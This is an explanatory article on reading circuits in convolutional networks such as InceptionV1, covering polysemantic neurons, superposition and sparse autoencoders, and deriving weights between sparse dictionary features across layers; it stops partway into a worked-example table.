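# Reading circuits between sparse dictionary features across convolutional layers

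## Convolutional networks, neurons with several meanings, and sparse dictionaries

A convolutional neural network turns an image into a prediction, such as the name of the object in it, by passing the image through a stack of layers. Each layer applies the same set of weights at every position in the image. Training sets these weights, and nobody chooses what each one is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the parts of a trained network respond to and how later parts compute their responses from earlier ones.

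In 2020 and 2021 a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, did this for parts of an image classifier called InceptionV1, largely by reading its weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the project in *Zoom In*, which defined the object of study, a circuit, as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are neurons (or combinations of neurons) and whose edges are the weights between them. Reading weights is appealing because they stay the same for every image. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), a later article in the series, compares them to the assembly instructions of a compiled program, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats them as the most natural starting point for a description that holds in every context.

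The approach used neurons as nodes, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a weight between two such neurons is hard to interpret. Interpretability researchers have since learned to replace neurons with other directions in a layer's activity, which they find with a separate model called a sparse autoencoder. A feature circuit read from weights would keep the convolution weights but use these learned directions as nodes instead of neurons.

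### One convolutional layer

At each position $p$ in the image, a layer holds a list of numbers, one per channel. A "neuron" here means one channel, which the network computes in the same way at every position. (Some authors count each position as a separate neuron; the circuits literature mostly does not.) If $x_i(p)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ in the earlier layer, then neuron $j$ in the next layer has the activity

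$$h_j(p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_j+\sum_{\delta}\sum_{i} W_{ji}(\delta)\,x_i(p+\delta)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t).$$

The inner sum runs over the earlier layer's channels. The outer sum runs over the kernel offsets $\delta$, which for a 3x3 kernel are the nine steps from one up and one left to one down and one right. The constant $b_j$ is a bias. The expression inside the brackets is a sum, so one can split it by earlier neuron and offset to see what each piece contributed. The ReLU then replaces any negative total with zero.

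The "weight" between two neurons $i$ and $j$ in a convolutional network is a small grid of numbers, $W_{ji}(\delta)$, with one entry for each offset $\delta$. A 3x3 kernel has nine entries, a 5x5 kernel has 25, and a 1x1 kernel has one. The top left entry determines whether activity of the earlier neuron, up and to the left of $p$, raises the later neuron at $p$ (if the entry is positive) or lowers it (if negative). Olah and colleagues describe a car-detecting neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 that is excited by windows at the top of its kernel and by wheels at the bottom, roughly matching their positions on a car.

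### InceptionV1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the architecture, which set the state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition for classifying and locating objects in photographs. It starts with three plain convolution layers, which circuits researchers call conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. Nine blocks follow, from mixed3a to mixed5b.

Each block runs four branches side by side on the same input. One branch is a 1x1 convolution and nothing else. Two others start with a 1x1 convolution that cuts down the number of channels, and then apply a 3x3 or a 5x5 convolution to what is left. The last branch takes the largest value of each channel within a small window (max pooling) and follows it with a 1x1 convolution. The block then concatenates the branches, meaning that it stacks their output channels into one long list, and the next block reads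 the whole list. Szegedy and colleagues give these channel counts for the first two blocks:

| Block | 1x1 branch | 3x3 branch | 5x5 branch | Pooling branch | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mixed3a | 64 | 128 | 32 | 32 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 128 | 192 | 96 | 64 | 480 |

A ReLU follows every convolution, including the 1x1 convolutions inside a branch, which makes the weights harder to read. For example, a neuron in the 5x5 branch of mixed3b connects to mixed3a through two kernels with a ReLU between them, so the network stores no single grid of weights between it and a given mixed3a neuron. Olah and colleagues multiply the two kernels together and ignore the ReLU to get an "expanded weight". This gives each 5x5 neuron in mixed3b 256 incoming grids of 25 numbers, or 6,400 numbers. People can only make sense of that many if they know what the 256 mixed3a neurons represent.

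### Polysemantic neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The standard example is neuron 55 of layer mixed4e, or 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether the three share a visual detail by using feature visualization, in which an optimizer adjusts an image until the neuron responds strongly to it. The resulting images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared detail to explain all three.

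The problem seems to get worse with depth. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, an earlier article on the same network, walks through the layers with example images. In mixed5a the neurons still have fairly specific targets, such as candles or brass instruments, but in mixed5b they no longer seem to match any particularly meaningful idea. (This is a judgement from looking at pictures, and nobody should read a rate of polysemanticity off it.)

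Olah and colleagues give a short argument for why neurons with several meanings make circuits so hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to a neuron in the next layer that also has five, all 25 pairs of meanings share one grid of weights, so nobody can consider them individually. Suppose there is a strong positive weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron that helps to recognize trucks, perhaps because car fronts are evidence of vehicles. The same weight also raises the truck neuron's activation whenever a cat appears, and other weights presumably have to lower it again. The grid of weights would be the same whichever pair of meanings explained it. Olah and colleagues concede that one can still list the cases in which a polysemantic neuron fires and reason about its circuits to some extent, but they count such neurons as a major obstacle to their program.

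### Superposition

The car detector in mixed4c is quite clean, but the next layer has no clean car neuron. Instead, that layer spreads the car signal across a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing cannot be due to difficulty telling them apart. Olah and colleagues suggest that training produces mixed neurons like these because the network then needs fewer neurons, and later layers can still recover whether a car or a dog was present as long as the two rarely appear together.

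They named this superposition, which usually means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, in directions that overlap. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. "Feature" in this literature usually means a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car. It has a narrower sense in the discussion of sparse dictionaries below.

Suppose a layer represents its features along unit vectors $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and the feature strengths on some image are $a_1, a_2, \dots$, so that the activation vector is $x=\sum_i a_i d_i$. Reading off feature $j$ by projecting onto its direction gives

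$$d_j\cdot x = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(d_i\cdot d_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference. It vanishes if all the directions are at right angles, but a layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ such directions. If the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with $n$. If only a few of the $a_i$ are nonzero at once, only a few terms interfere.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can find such arrangements. They trained tiny ReLU networks on synthetic data to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs, with the features in each pair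 pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, a feature at strength 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on each of the other two (the cosines of 72 and 144 degrees). A slightly negative bias followed by a ReLU sets all four false readings to zero and reduces the true reading a little.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks. Theoretical work has continued since, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one in which the features active at any moment are far fewer than the neurons, and the neurons are far fewer than the features.

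Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons, though. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to eliminate it in language models by forcing activations to be extremely sparse, in some runs with only one neuron active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation uses a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs A, B, C and D, each with a different correct prediction. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A correctly but must split its probability among three options otherwise, for an average cross-entropy loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two options, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Image classifiers generally train on cross-entropy too, so something similar could happen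 in InceptionV1. In that case, no analysis of the neuron's output could separate the two meanings, because the output is the same for A and B.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the main cause of neurons having several meanings, we can try to recover a long list of directions, few of which are active at a time. Dictionary learning is the problem of finding such a list from examples, and training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way to attempt it that takes little compute. An SAE rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. From here on, "feature" means one of these learned directions, whether or not it matches anything a person would recognize.

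Take an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and a dictionary of $m$ features, with $m$ usually several times $n$. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f_k(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_k\cdot(x-b)+c_k\big).$$

Here $e_k$ is the encoder vector of feature $k$, $c_k$ is a bias for that feature, and $b$ is a bias for the whole layer, which centres the data. The decoder then adds up the active features:

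$$\hat x=b+\sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k(x)\,d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the decoder vector of feature $k$, the direction it contributes when active. Whatever the sum fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error,

$$\varepsilon(x)=x-\hat x.$$

Training makes this error small while keeping most of the $f_k$ at zero. Bricken and colleagues get the zeros from a penalty on the total activity, and minimize the average over many activation vectors of

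$$\lVert\varepsilon(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{k} f_k(x).$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Each $d_k$ is also held at length one, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the activities and stretching the decoder vectors. A known side effect of the penalty is that it pulls every activity towards zero, including those that should be large.

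TopK avoids this by fixing the number of active features directly. Makhzani and Frey proposed the rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied it to GPT-2 small and GPT-4, both transformers. In the version that *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses for vision models, the SAE computes all the $f_k(x)$ as above, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

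$$z(x)=\mathrm{TopK}\big(f_1(x),\dots,f_m(x)\big).$$

The decoder uses $z$ in place of $f$, and the main training objective in Gao and colleagues' basic form is the squared reconstruction error. On their language models, TopK gave better reconstructions than the penalty at the same sparsity. With TopK, however, a feature's encoder vector alone no longer determines whether the feature is active in a circuit, since the feature is set to zero if $K$ others are stronger.

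A feature's encoder vector $e_k$ and decoder vector $d_k$ can differ, although the earliest TopK autoencoders tied them together as the same vector. Bricken and colleagues found that in their SAEs, which they trained on a one-layer transformer, features with similar decoder vectors had encoder vectors that tilted away from each other. A made-up example with $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(0.8,0.6)$ shows why. If the SAE read feature 1 along $d_1$, feature 2 at strength 1 would register as 0.8 of feature 1. Reading along $e_1=(1,-\tfrac43)$ instead still gives 1 for feature 1 but gives 0 for feature 2. The cosine similarity between $e_1$ and $d_1$ is then only 0.6. Real dictionaries have too many features to cancel every overlap this way, but the effect is still visible in them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer language model, reported a median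 similarity of 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors.

The encoder is deliberately weak, consisting of a linear map followed by a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger dictionary learning algorithms but worried that these might recover features the network itself cannot access. The network's own next layer can do roughly what this encoder does, which matters if the aim is to describe what later layers compute from earlier ones.

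### From an image to activation vectors

Bricken and colleagues worked on text, where each token (a word or part of a word) has one activation vector. A convolutional layer has one for each position in a grid over the image, and in mixed3b each vector contains 480 numbers. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on such vectors, sampling ten positions from each training image.

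The same dictionary applies at every position, so a feature has an activity $f_k(x(p))$ at each position $p$, and we can map where in the image it is active, just as we can for a neuron. The encoder of a penalty-trained SAE is a 1x1 convolution followed by a ReLU, with features as its output channels. Features can therefore replace neurons as the nodes of a circuit, and we would expect the connection between two features to have a spatial layout too. But the network stores grids of weights only between neurons, so we still need to define the edge between two features.

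## How circuits are read from the weights between neurons

The circuit definition in *Zoom In* allows directions as nodes alongside single neurons, and the article's glossary gives a formula for the edges between them. Two nodes share an edge when their layers are adjacent. Between two directions, Olah and colleagues give the edge the weight $n_1Wn_2^{\top}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are row vectors listing how much of each neuron a direction contains, and $W$ is the matrix of weights between the layers. A convolutional layer has one such matrix for every kernel offset, so the edge is again a small grid. With $u$ for the earlier direction and $v$ for the later one, its entries are

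$$w_{vu}(\delta)=\sum_{j}\sum_{i} v_j\,W_{ji}(\delta)\,u_i.$$

If $u$ and $v$ each contain a single neuron, the sum reduces to the stored weight $W_{ji}(\delta)$. The definition already covered circuits between learned features four years before Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1, but it doesn't specify whether to use a feature's encoder vector or its decoder vector. Olah and colleagues use "feature" for any node, including single neurons. Most of their published circuits have single neurons as nodes, and the method is easiest to follow in that case.

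### Reading a single kernel

In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) splits the work into two steps, first understanding the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. The order matters in every layer except the first, where the inputs are the red, green and blue values of the image, so anyone can view the kernels as small pictures.

The group's best-studied case is a family of ten curve detectors in mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, in its own orientation. To identify them, Olah and colleagues optimized images to excite each neuron and collected the ImageNet photographs that excited it most, and both sets of images contained curves. The neurons also fired for synthetic drawings of curves near the right orientation, but not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers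 rotated a photograph that excited one detector, its response gradually faded and the detector for the next orientation took over. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, warns against relying on extreme examples, because a neuron might also respond weakly to a second kind of stimulus, which would show up only in its responses to ordinary images.

Once both ends have names, one can look at the kernel between them. Olah and colleagues take an early curve detector, a less sophisticated version of the same thing in the layer before, and a full curve detector with the same orientation. The kernel between the two is a 5x5 grid, in which they found strong positive (excitatory) entries arranged in the shape of the curve itself, with small negative (inhibitory) or zero entries around them. A made-up kernel for the top of a circle would look something like this, with the top row of the grid first:

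$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2&3&2&0\\2&1&-1&1&2\\1&-1&-1&-1&1\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the early detector has activity 1 at the seven positions that trace this arc and 0 everywhere else. The kernel then adds 2+3+2+2+2+1+1 = 13 to the later neuron's total. If the same arc sits one row lower, the kernel adds only 3. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve only when they line up into a longer curve, each roughly tangent to it.

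Other kernels into the same neuron fit this account. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at every point along the curve. When an early detector's orientation is close but not identical to the later neuron's, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two match better. The whole arrangement of weights rotates from one curve detector in the family to the next. Olah and colleagues call this an equivariant circuit, and it means that understanding the kernels of one curve detector is mostly enough to understand those of the other nine.

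The spatial layout of the weights is more informative in some layers than in others. In the last block, mixed5b, the weights of many neurons form horizontal bands. *Visualizing Weights* reports the same banding in the last few layers of other models that average over all image positions after their final convolution. Because conv2d1 is a 1x1 convolution, each of its kernels is a single number with no spatial layout, but that number can still be informative. For example, some conv2d1 neurons respond to an edge whichever side of it is dark because they have positive weights for pairs of conv2d0 edge filters that detect the same pattern with dark and light swapped.

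### Dogs and cars

Circuits can be read across several layers. In one four-layer circuit, Olah and colleagues found separate sets of neurons for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. The two pathways run in parallel for three layers and inhibit each other at each step. Another set of neurons then receives positive weights from both pathways and responds to dog heads facing either way. The positions of the weights within the kernels also make sense. For example, a neuron for a head with a neck attached has positive weights from head detectors only on the side where the head should be.

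A circuit of this kind predicts how edits to the network will change its behavior. Olah's talk reports that when the group removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking diagram, because a wrong account of the neuron would have given no particular reason to expect that error. It does not test the individual kernels, though, since removing a neuron removes all of its connections at once.

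*Visualizing Weights* shows the layout of the mixed4c car detector, with windows above wheels, without picking out individual input neurons. For each offset, it treats the weights from all the earlier neurons as a direction in the earlier layer and optimizes an image to excite that direction. The resulting grid of images gives an overview of what excites the car detector at each offset. The grid can mislead where an offset has strong weights from several unrelated neurons, because a single image has to represent them all.

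The car circuit becomes much harder to read when followed forward, because the next layer spreads the car signal over its dog neurons. Each of these connections is a kernel from a neuron that is easy to label to one that is not. Viewed alone, a connection shows evidence of a car exciting a dog detector, which looks like a mistake until one notices how many dog neurons receive the same evidence.

In the formula above, the node missing from the diagram is a direction $v$ with modest coefficients on many neurons. The 2020 definition permits such a node, but the researchers had no general method for finding one.

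### Choosing which weights to look at

Even with clean neurons there are too many kernels to inspect. The usual answer is to look at the largest. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families and drew example circuits for each layer. They ranked a neuron's inputs by the L2 norm of the kernel,

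$$\lVert W_{ji}\rVert=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{\delta}W_{ji}(\delta)^2},$$

and published, for each neuron, its kernels from the 50 strongest inputs and to the 50 strongest outputs, so that readers could check for cherry-picking. The ranking depends only on the weights. It ignores how often or how strongly the earlier neuron fires, so a large kernel from a neuron that is nearly always silent ranks above a moderate kernel from a busy one.

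Sometimes the largest weights are enough to suggest a rule. *An Overview of Early Vision* describes a neuron in mixed3a that detects the absence of colour. Nearly all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it computes roughly NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...). Other neurons have dozens of similar inputs, and for these *Visualizing Weights* recommends factorization, which approximates a large set of kernels by a few groups of input neurons:

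$$W_{ji}(\delta)\approx\sum_{r=1}^{R}S_{jr}(\delta)\,C_{ri}.$$

Here $C_{ri}$ is the share of earlier neuron $i$ in group $r$, and $S_{jr}(\delta)$ is a single grid describing how the whole group affects neuron $j$. The article uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which forbids negative entries in the factors, and often a one-sided version that restricts only one factor. The groups then only add neurons together, which makes them easier to name.

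High-low frequency detectors show why this is useful. These neurons in mixed3a respond where fine texture on one side meets smooth or blurry texture on the other, as often happens at the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. Nobody on the project had expected to find them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* examines how they get their orientation. The previous layer might already contain cruder oriented versions, or it might contain unoriented detectors of fine and coarse texture that the kernel arranges in space.

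The weights can be used to distinguish between these explanations. Most of the kernels from conv2d2 to the high-low frequency detector mixed3a 110 are either positive on the left and negative on the right, or the reverse. When the researchers factorized the weights of six high-low frequency detectors together, two factors accounted for much of the structure, one made of high-frequency neurons and the other of low-frequency neurons. Each detector combines these two factors in a different spatial pattern, which supports the second explanation. The factorization also replaces 192 input channels with two.

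Each factor is a weighted sum of neurons. The five neurons shown for the high-frequency factor have coefficients from 0.93 to 0.55, and the five for the low-frequency factor have coefficients from 0.44 to 0.34. The circuits researchers were thus already sometimes using directions as nodes, and they got those directions from the weights instead of from activity.

*Visualizing Weights* lists several drawbacks of using these factors. A factor can be polysemantic. For a boundary detector, for example, the basic method puts detectors of high-to-low and low-to-high transitions into the same component. The network also applies its ReLUs to neurons, not factors, which complicates any account of what happens next. And because each neuron or family gets its own factors, the results are hard to combine into a description of the whole model without converting them back into neurons. A sparse dictionary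 would help with this last problem, since it supplies one list of directions for the whole layer, but the ReLUs would still act on neurons.

### Expanded weights and the operations they leave out

The 5x5 kernel between the early and full curve detectors, described above as if the network stored it, is really an expanded weight, which skips the bottleneck of 32 channels that the branch's 1x1 convolution produces. Write $A_{ki}$ for the 1x1 weight from earlier neuron $i$ to bottleneck channel $k$, and $B_{jk}(\delta)$ for the 5x5 weight from there to neuron $j$. The expanded weight is

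$$E_{ji}(\delta)=\sum_{k}B_{jk}(\delta)\,A_{ki}.$$

Olah and colleagues think of this as one large weight matrix, which has low rank because all 256 inputs have to pass through the 32 channels in the middle. Leaving those channels out of the diagram helps because the method works best with monosemantic neurons, and the channels compress so much information that they are often polysemantic. The connection to the wider layer before them can be easier to interpret.

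The same operation can span several full layers. If both convolutions have spatial extent, their offsets add, and the expanded weight is a sum over every route from the earlier position to the later one. The researchers compute expanded weights as gradients through the network, after removing each nonlinear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one. Expanding the weights sometimes reveals a simpler structure. For example, the five strongest inputs of mixed3b 208 are all neurons in mixed3a that compare colour with black and white, which is hard to interpret on its own. Expanding one layer further back, to conv2d2, shows that together they detect an absence of colour in the centre of the window. Over several layers, the expanded weights tend to form smooth, rounded shapes that remind the researchers of electron orbitals, but their meaning is unclear.

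For a 5x5 branch, the formula for $E_{ji}$ leaves out the ReLU on each bottleneck channel. The multiplication would be exact, apart from constants, if every bottleneck channel stayed positive. When a channel's total is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, but the expanded weight still counts the channel's contribution.

Boundary detectors show that this can change the qualitative conclusion. They respond to a change in texture in either direction. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activity of a fine-texture neuron to the left and right of some point. In a stripped-down version of the circuit, one high-low frequency detector computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, its mirror image computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, and the boundary detector adds them up:

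$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)=|a-b|,\qquad\text{but}\qquad (a-b)+(b-a)=0.$$

With the ReLUs in place, the boundary detector responds whenever the two sides differ, but leaving them out makes fine texture appear to have no effect on it. *Visualizing Weights* found this cancellation in the real network. The neuron conv2d2 89 can strongly influence the high-low frequency detectors that feed mixed3b 345, a boundary detector, yet its influence cancels out in the expanded weights between conv2d2 89 and mixed3b 345.

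As remedies, the article suggests finding the largest gradient that any input could produce between the two neurons, taking the gradient on one particular image, or collecting gradients over many images and factorizing them into typical cases. Gradients on particular images bring back the dependence on inputs that reading weights was supposed to avoid.

A max pooling branch has weights only in the 1x1 convolution that follows its 3x3 pooling window, so it stores one number per pair of neurons rather than a grid. *An Overview of Early Vision* draws such a connection by copying the weight to every position in the pooling region. The drawing correctly shows where the earlier neuron can have an effect, but not how the effects combine. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the earlier neuron has activity 1 at all nine positions. Reading the drawing as an ordinary kernel gives a contribution of 4.5, but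 the network adds only 0.5, because max pooling keeps only the largest activity. The architecture also has a max pooling step and a normalization step between conv2d2 and mixed3a, so a plain kernel drawn between those layers omits both.

### Rewriting the curve detectors by hand

If people can read an algorithm from the weights, they should be able to write it down again. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tried this for the curve detectors. The circuit runs through all five early layers and involves about 50,000 parameters, but its outline is short. Small edge filters combine into rudimentary lines, which combine into lines and early curves, which combine into full curves. At each stage, the positive weights run along the shape that the later neuron detects, as in the 5x5 kernel above. Most of the parameters are rotated copies of the same few patterns, which reduces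 the amount someone has to understand by a factor of roughly 50.

One of the researchers then chose weights for a replacement without consulting the trained values, following only the account of how each family of shapes combines the one before. According to Olah's talk, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over the five layers. Any behaviour that these hand-written neurons share with the trained ones therefore has to come from the stated algorithm. Copying the trained weights and deleting a few would have been much weaker evidence, since the copy could have worked for reasons nobody had understood.

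The researchers showed synthetic curves to both sets of neurons and measured their responses. The hand-written neurons approximate the originals across a range of radii and orientations, but they lack the originals' robustness to colour and texture. Synthetic drawings on plain backgrounds are a favourable test for them because such images require little of that robustness. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, Neel Nanda describes a stronger result, in which the group inserted the hand-coded neurons into the network and "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. He gives no figure, and the same list includes the question of how much of the original performance hand-coded curve detectors can recover.

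So the test is good evidence that the large, tidy weights are enough to detect curves. It shows less about whether the trained neurons do anything else, though the loss of robustness suggests that they do. Still, very few claims about the inside of a neural network had been tested this rigorously at the time.

### Small weights and unreadable neurons

Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second algorithm in the curve circuit, but they mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand. *Visualizing Weights* describes a long tail of such weights across the network, which at some point become impractical to inspect, and says of how much they matter, "We don't know". The car example gives a reason to doubt that they are mostly noise. If a layer spreads one signal over many neurons, the weights that carry it onward may each be small, and anyone who looks only at the largest weights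 will miss them. The article mentions networks trained to have few nonzero weights as a possible solution, but regards it as speculative whether conclusions from them would carry over to ordinary networks.

Coverage was also uneven. Olah said in his talk that the group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with around 80% coverage in early vision. Every worked example of a kernel from mixed3b or earlier comes from that well-understood part. Polysemantic neurons were the main obstacle in later layers, and the group could only hope to "unfold" a network into pure features or train one without such neurons.

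The evidence from models other than InceptionV1 was even weaker. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors also appeared in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but Olah and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. Showing that the circuits recur would require finding the same weight structure between matching neurons in each model.

At the end of his talk, Olah raises the open question of whether some features are never seen because they are always small parts of many neurons. Early vision turned out to contain such features. The group had described the curve detectors as jointly covering every orientation, but Gorton used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors, which fill gaps in the set visible from individual neurons. A circuit diagram whose nodes are all neurons leaves out these additional detectors.

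## How to compute a weight between two dictionary features

The edge formula in *Zoom In* takes one direction from each layer, but a dictionary feature has two: an encoder vector and a decoder vector. We can work out which vector to use at each end of the edge by following a feature's activity through the layer's arithmetic to the next dictionary.

### From one dictionary to the next

Suppose that a single convolution, and nothing else, connects an earlier layer to a later one. If $x(p)$ and $y(p)$ are the activation vectors of the two layers at position $p$, then

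$$y(p)=a+\sum_{\delta}W(\delta)\,x(p+\delta).$$

Here $W(\delta)$ is the matrix of weights for kernel offset $\delta$, with a row for each later neuron and a column for each earlier neuron, and $a$ holds the later neurons' biases. Real layers also apply a ReLU to $y$, which this derivation ignores.

The earlier layer's SAE splits the activation vector into a bias, a sum of features and the reconstruction error:

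$$x(p)=b+\sum_i f_i(p)\,d_i+\varepsilon(p).$$

The subscript $i$ now indexes features instead of neurons, and $f_i(p)$ is short for $f_i(x(p))$. This equation is exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder after the other terms.

The later layer has its own SAE, whose vectors and biases carry a prime. Before its ReLU, feature $j$ of this SAE has the total

$$s_j(p)=e'_j\cdot\big(y(p)-b'\big)+c'_j.$$

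Substituting the first two equations into the third gives

$$s_j(p)=\sum_{\delta}\sum_i V_{ji}(\delta)\,f_i(p+\delta)\;+\;B_j\;+\;\sum_{\delta}e'_j\cdot W(\delta)\,\varepsilon(p+\delta),$$

where

$$V_{ji}(\delta)=e'_j\cdot W(\delta)\,d_i,\qquad B_j=c'_j+e'_j\cdot\Big(a-b'+\sum_{\delta}W(\delta)\,b\Big).$$

The feature-to-feature weight $V_{ji}(\delta)$ is a small grid. We can read it, including its signs, like the weight between two neurons because feature activities are never negative.

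The bias term $B_j$ does not depend on the image. It includes the later feature's response to $b$, the earlier SAE's output when none of its features are active. If the network pads the edges of the image with zeros, as most do, the padded positions contain zero instead of $b$, so $B_j$ differs slightly near the border. The last term passes the reconstruction error through the same weights, and its contribution is not attributed to any feature.

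Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give a closely analogous derivation for language models. They substitute an SAE's reconstruction into the next attention layer of a transformer, which moves information between tokens, and get one term per feature and one for the bias. They leave out the reconstruction error because they expect a well-trained SAE to capture the dominant structure. The convolutional case is simpler in that each feature contributes to a convolution separately. An attention score multiplies two projections of the activations together, so features enter it in pairs.

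The formula also predicts the effect of ablating a feature. Bricken and colleagues ablate a feature in their transformer by subtracting $f_i\,d_i$ from the activation vector and running the rest of the model as usual. If we did this at position $p+\delta$ in a linear convolutional layer, the later feature's total at $p$ would fall by exactly $V_{ji}(\delta)\,f_i(p+\delta)$, because the subtraction leaves the error and all the other features unchanged.

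### Why the two ends use different vectors

The weight uses the sending feature's decoder vector $d_i$ because raising $f_i$ by 1 changes the reconstruction by $d_i$, and the convolution then acts on that change. The encoder vector $e_i$ helps determine $f_i$ but has no further effect on what the next layer receives.

In the earlier two-feature example, $d_1=(1,0)$ and $e_1=(1,-\tfrac43)$. If a later neuron takes input only from the second of the two earlier neurons, with weight 1, then feature 1's weight to the later neuron should be 0, because feature 1 adds nothing to that second neuron. Projecting from $e_1$ instead of $d_1$ would wrongly give $-\tfrac43$.

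The later feature's activity depends on $e'_j$, not on its decoder vector $d'_j$. The decoder vector matters only when computing weights from this feature to features in the next layer.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, make a more general case for two directions per concept in deep vision networks. (Their names are the reverse of the usual SAE names: their "encoding direction" plays the role of the decoder vector, and their "decoding direction" that of the encoder vector.) They start from a model in which the activation vector at one position is

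$$x=\alpha s+\beta u,$$

where $s$ is the direction that carries the concept, $\alpha$ is how strongly the concept is present, and $u$ is a distractor that has nothing to do with it. A filter $w$ recovers $\alpha$ exactly if $w\cdot s=1$ and $w\cdot u=0$. The vector $e_1$ above meets both conditions, with $d_1$ as the signal and $d_2$ as the distractor. The filter depends on what else the layer represents, so changing the distractor changes the best $w$ even if $s$ stays the same.

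They also use a formula from earlier work to estimate the signal direction from the filter's output $z=w\cdot x$:

$$\hat s=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[x,z]}{\mathrm{var}[z]}.$$

This is the average change in the activation vector per unit of $z$. It is a poor substitute for $d_i$ in a circuit if features tend to occur together. For example, if a wheel feature usually appears with a window feature, the estimate for wheels includes part of the window direction, and an edge computed from it would include some of the effect of windows. An SAE fits all its decoder vectors jointly, so it may separate the two.

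Some evidence from language models suggests that the choice between encoder and decoder vectors matters in practice. Liu and Deng tested whether SAE features correspond to recognizable groups of tokens, once with encoder vectors and the model's input embedding, and once with decoder vectors and its output weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features passed the encoder test in the first layers, but almost none did after the first third of the model. Almost none passed the decoder test in the first layers, but more than 50% did in the last. The two tests gave similar results in two Gemma-2 models, which use the same matrix for input and output and whose SAEs have closely aligned encoder and decoder vectors.

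They then checked the decoder side by ablation. Removing a feature that passed the decoder test changed the model's score for that feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for a failing feature with a decoder vector of about the same length. They point out that this supports claims about what a feature writes but is not the right test for what its encoder reads.

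The formula also works for circuits that mix features with other kinds of node. Replacing $e'_j$ with a vector that has a 1 for a single later neuron and zeros elsewhere gives the weight from a feature to that neuron. Replacing $d_i$ in the same way gives the weight from an earlier neuron. At the top of the network, the weight vector of a class such as "fire truck" can replace the later encoder vector. Doumanoglou and colleagues use essentially this construction to map how much a concept contributes to a class at each position. They compute a coefficient from the class vector and the writing direction, then multiply it by the concept's strength at each position, which they get from the reading direction.

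### A worked example

Consider a 1x1 convolution between two layers of two neurons each, so that there is only one offset. Let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=(0,1),\quad d_3=(0.6,0.8),\qquad e'=(0.8,0.6).$$

Multiplying the first decoder vector by $W$ gives $W d_1=(1,0.5)$, so its weight to the later feature is $0.8\times1+0.6\times0.5=1.1$. The other two weights are computed the same way. The last column of the table is used in a comparison below.

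| Earlier feature | $d_i$ | $W d_i$ | Weight, using $e'=(0.8,0.6)$ | Weight, using $d'=(0,1)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
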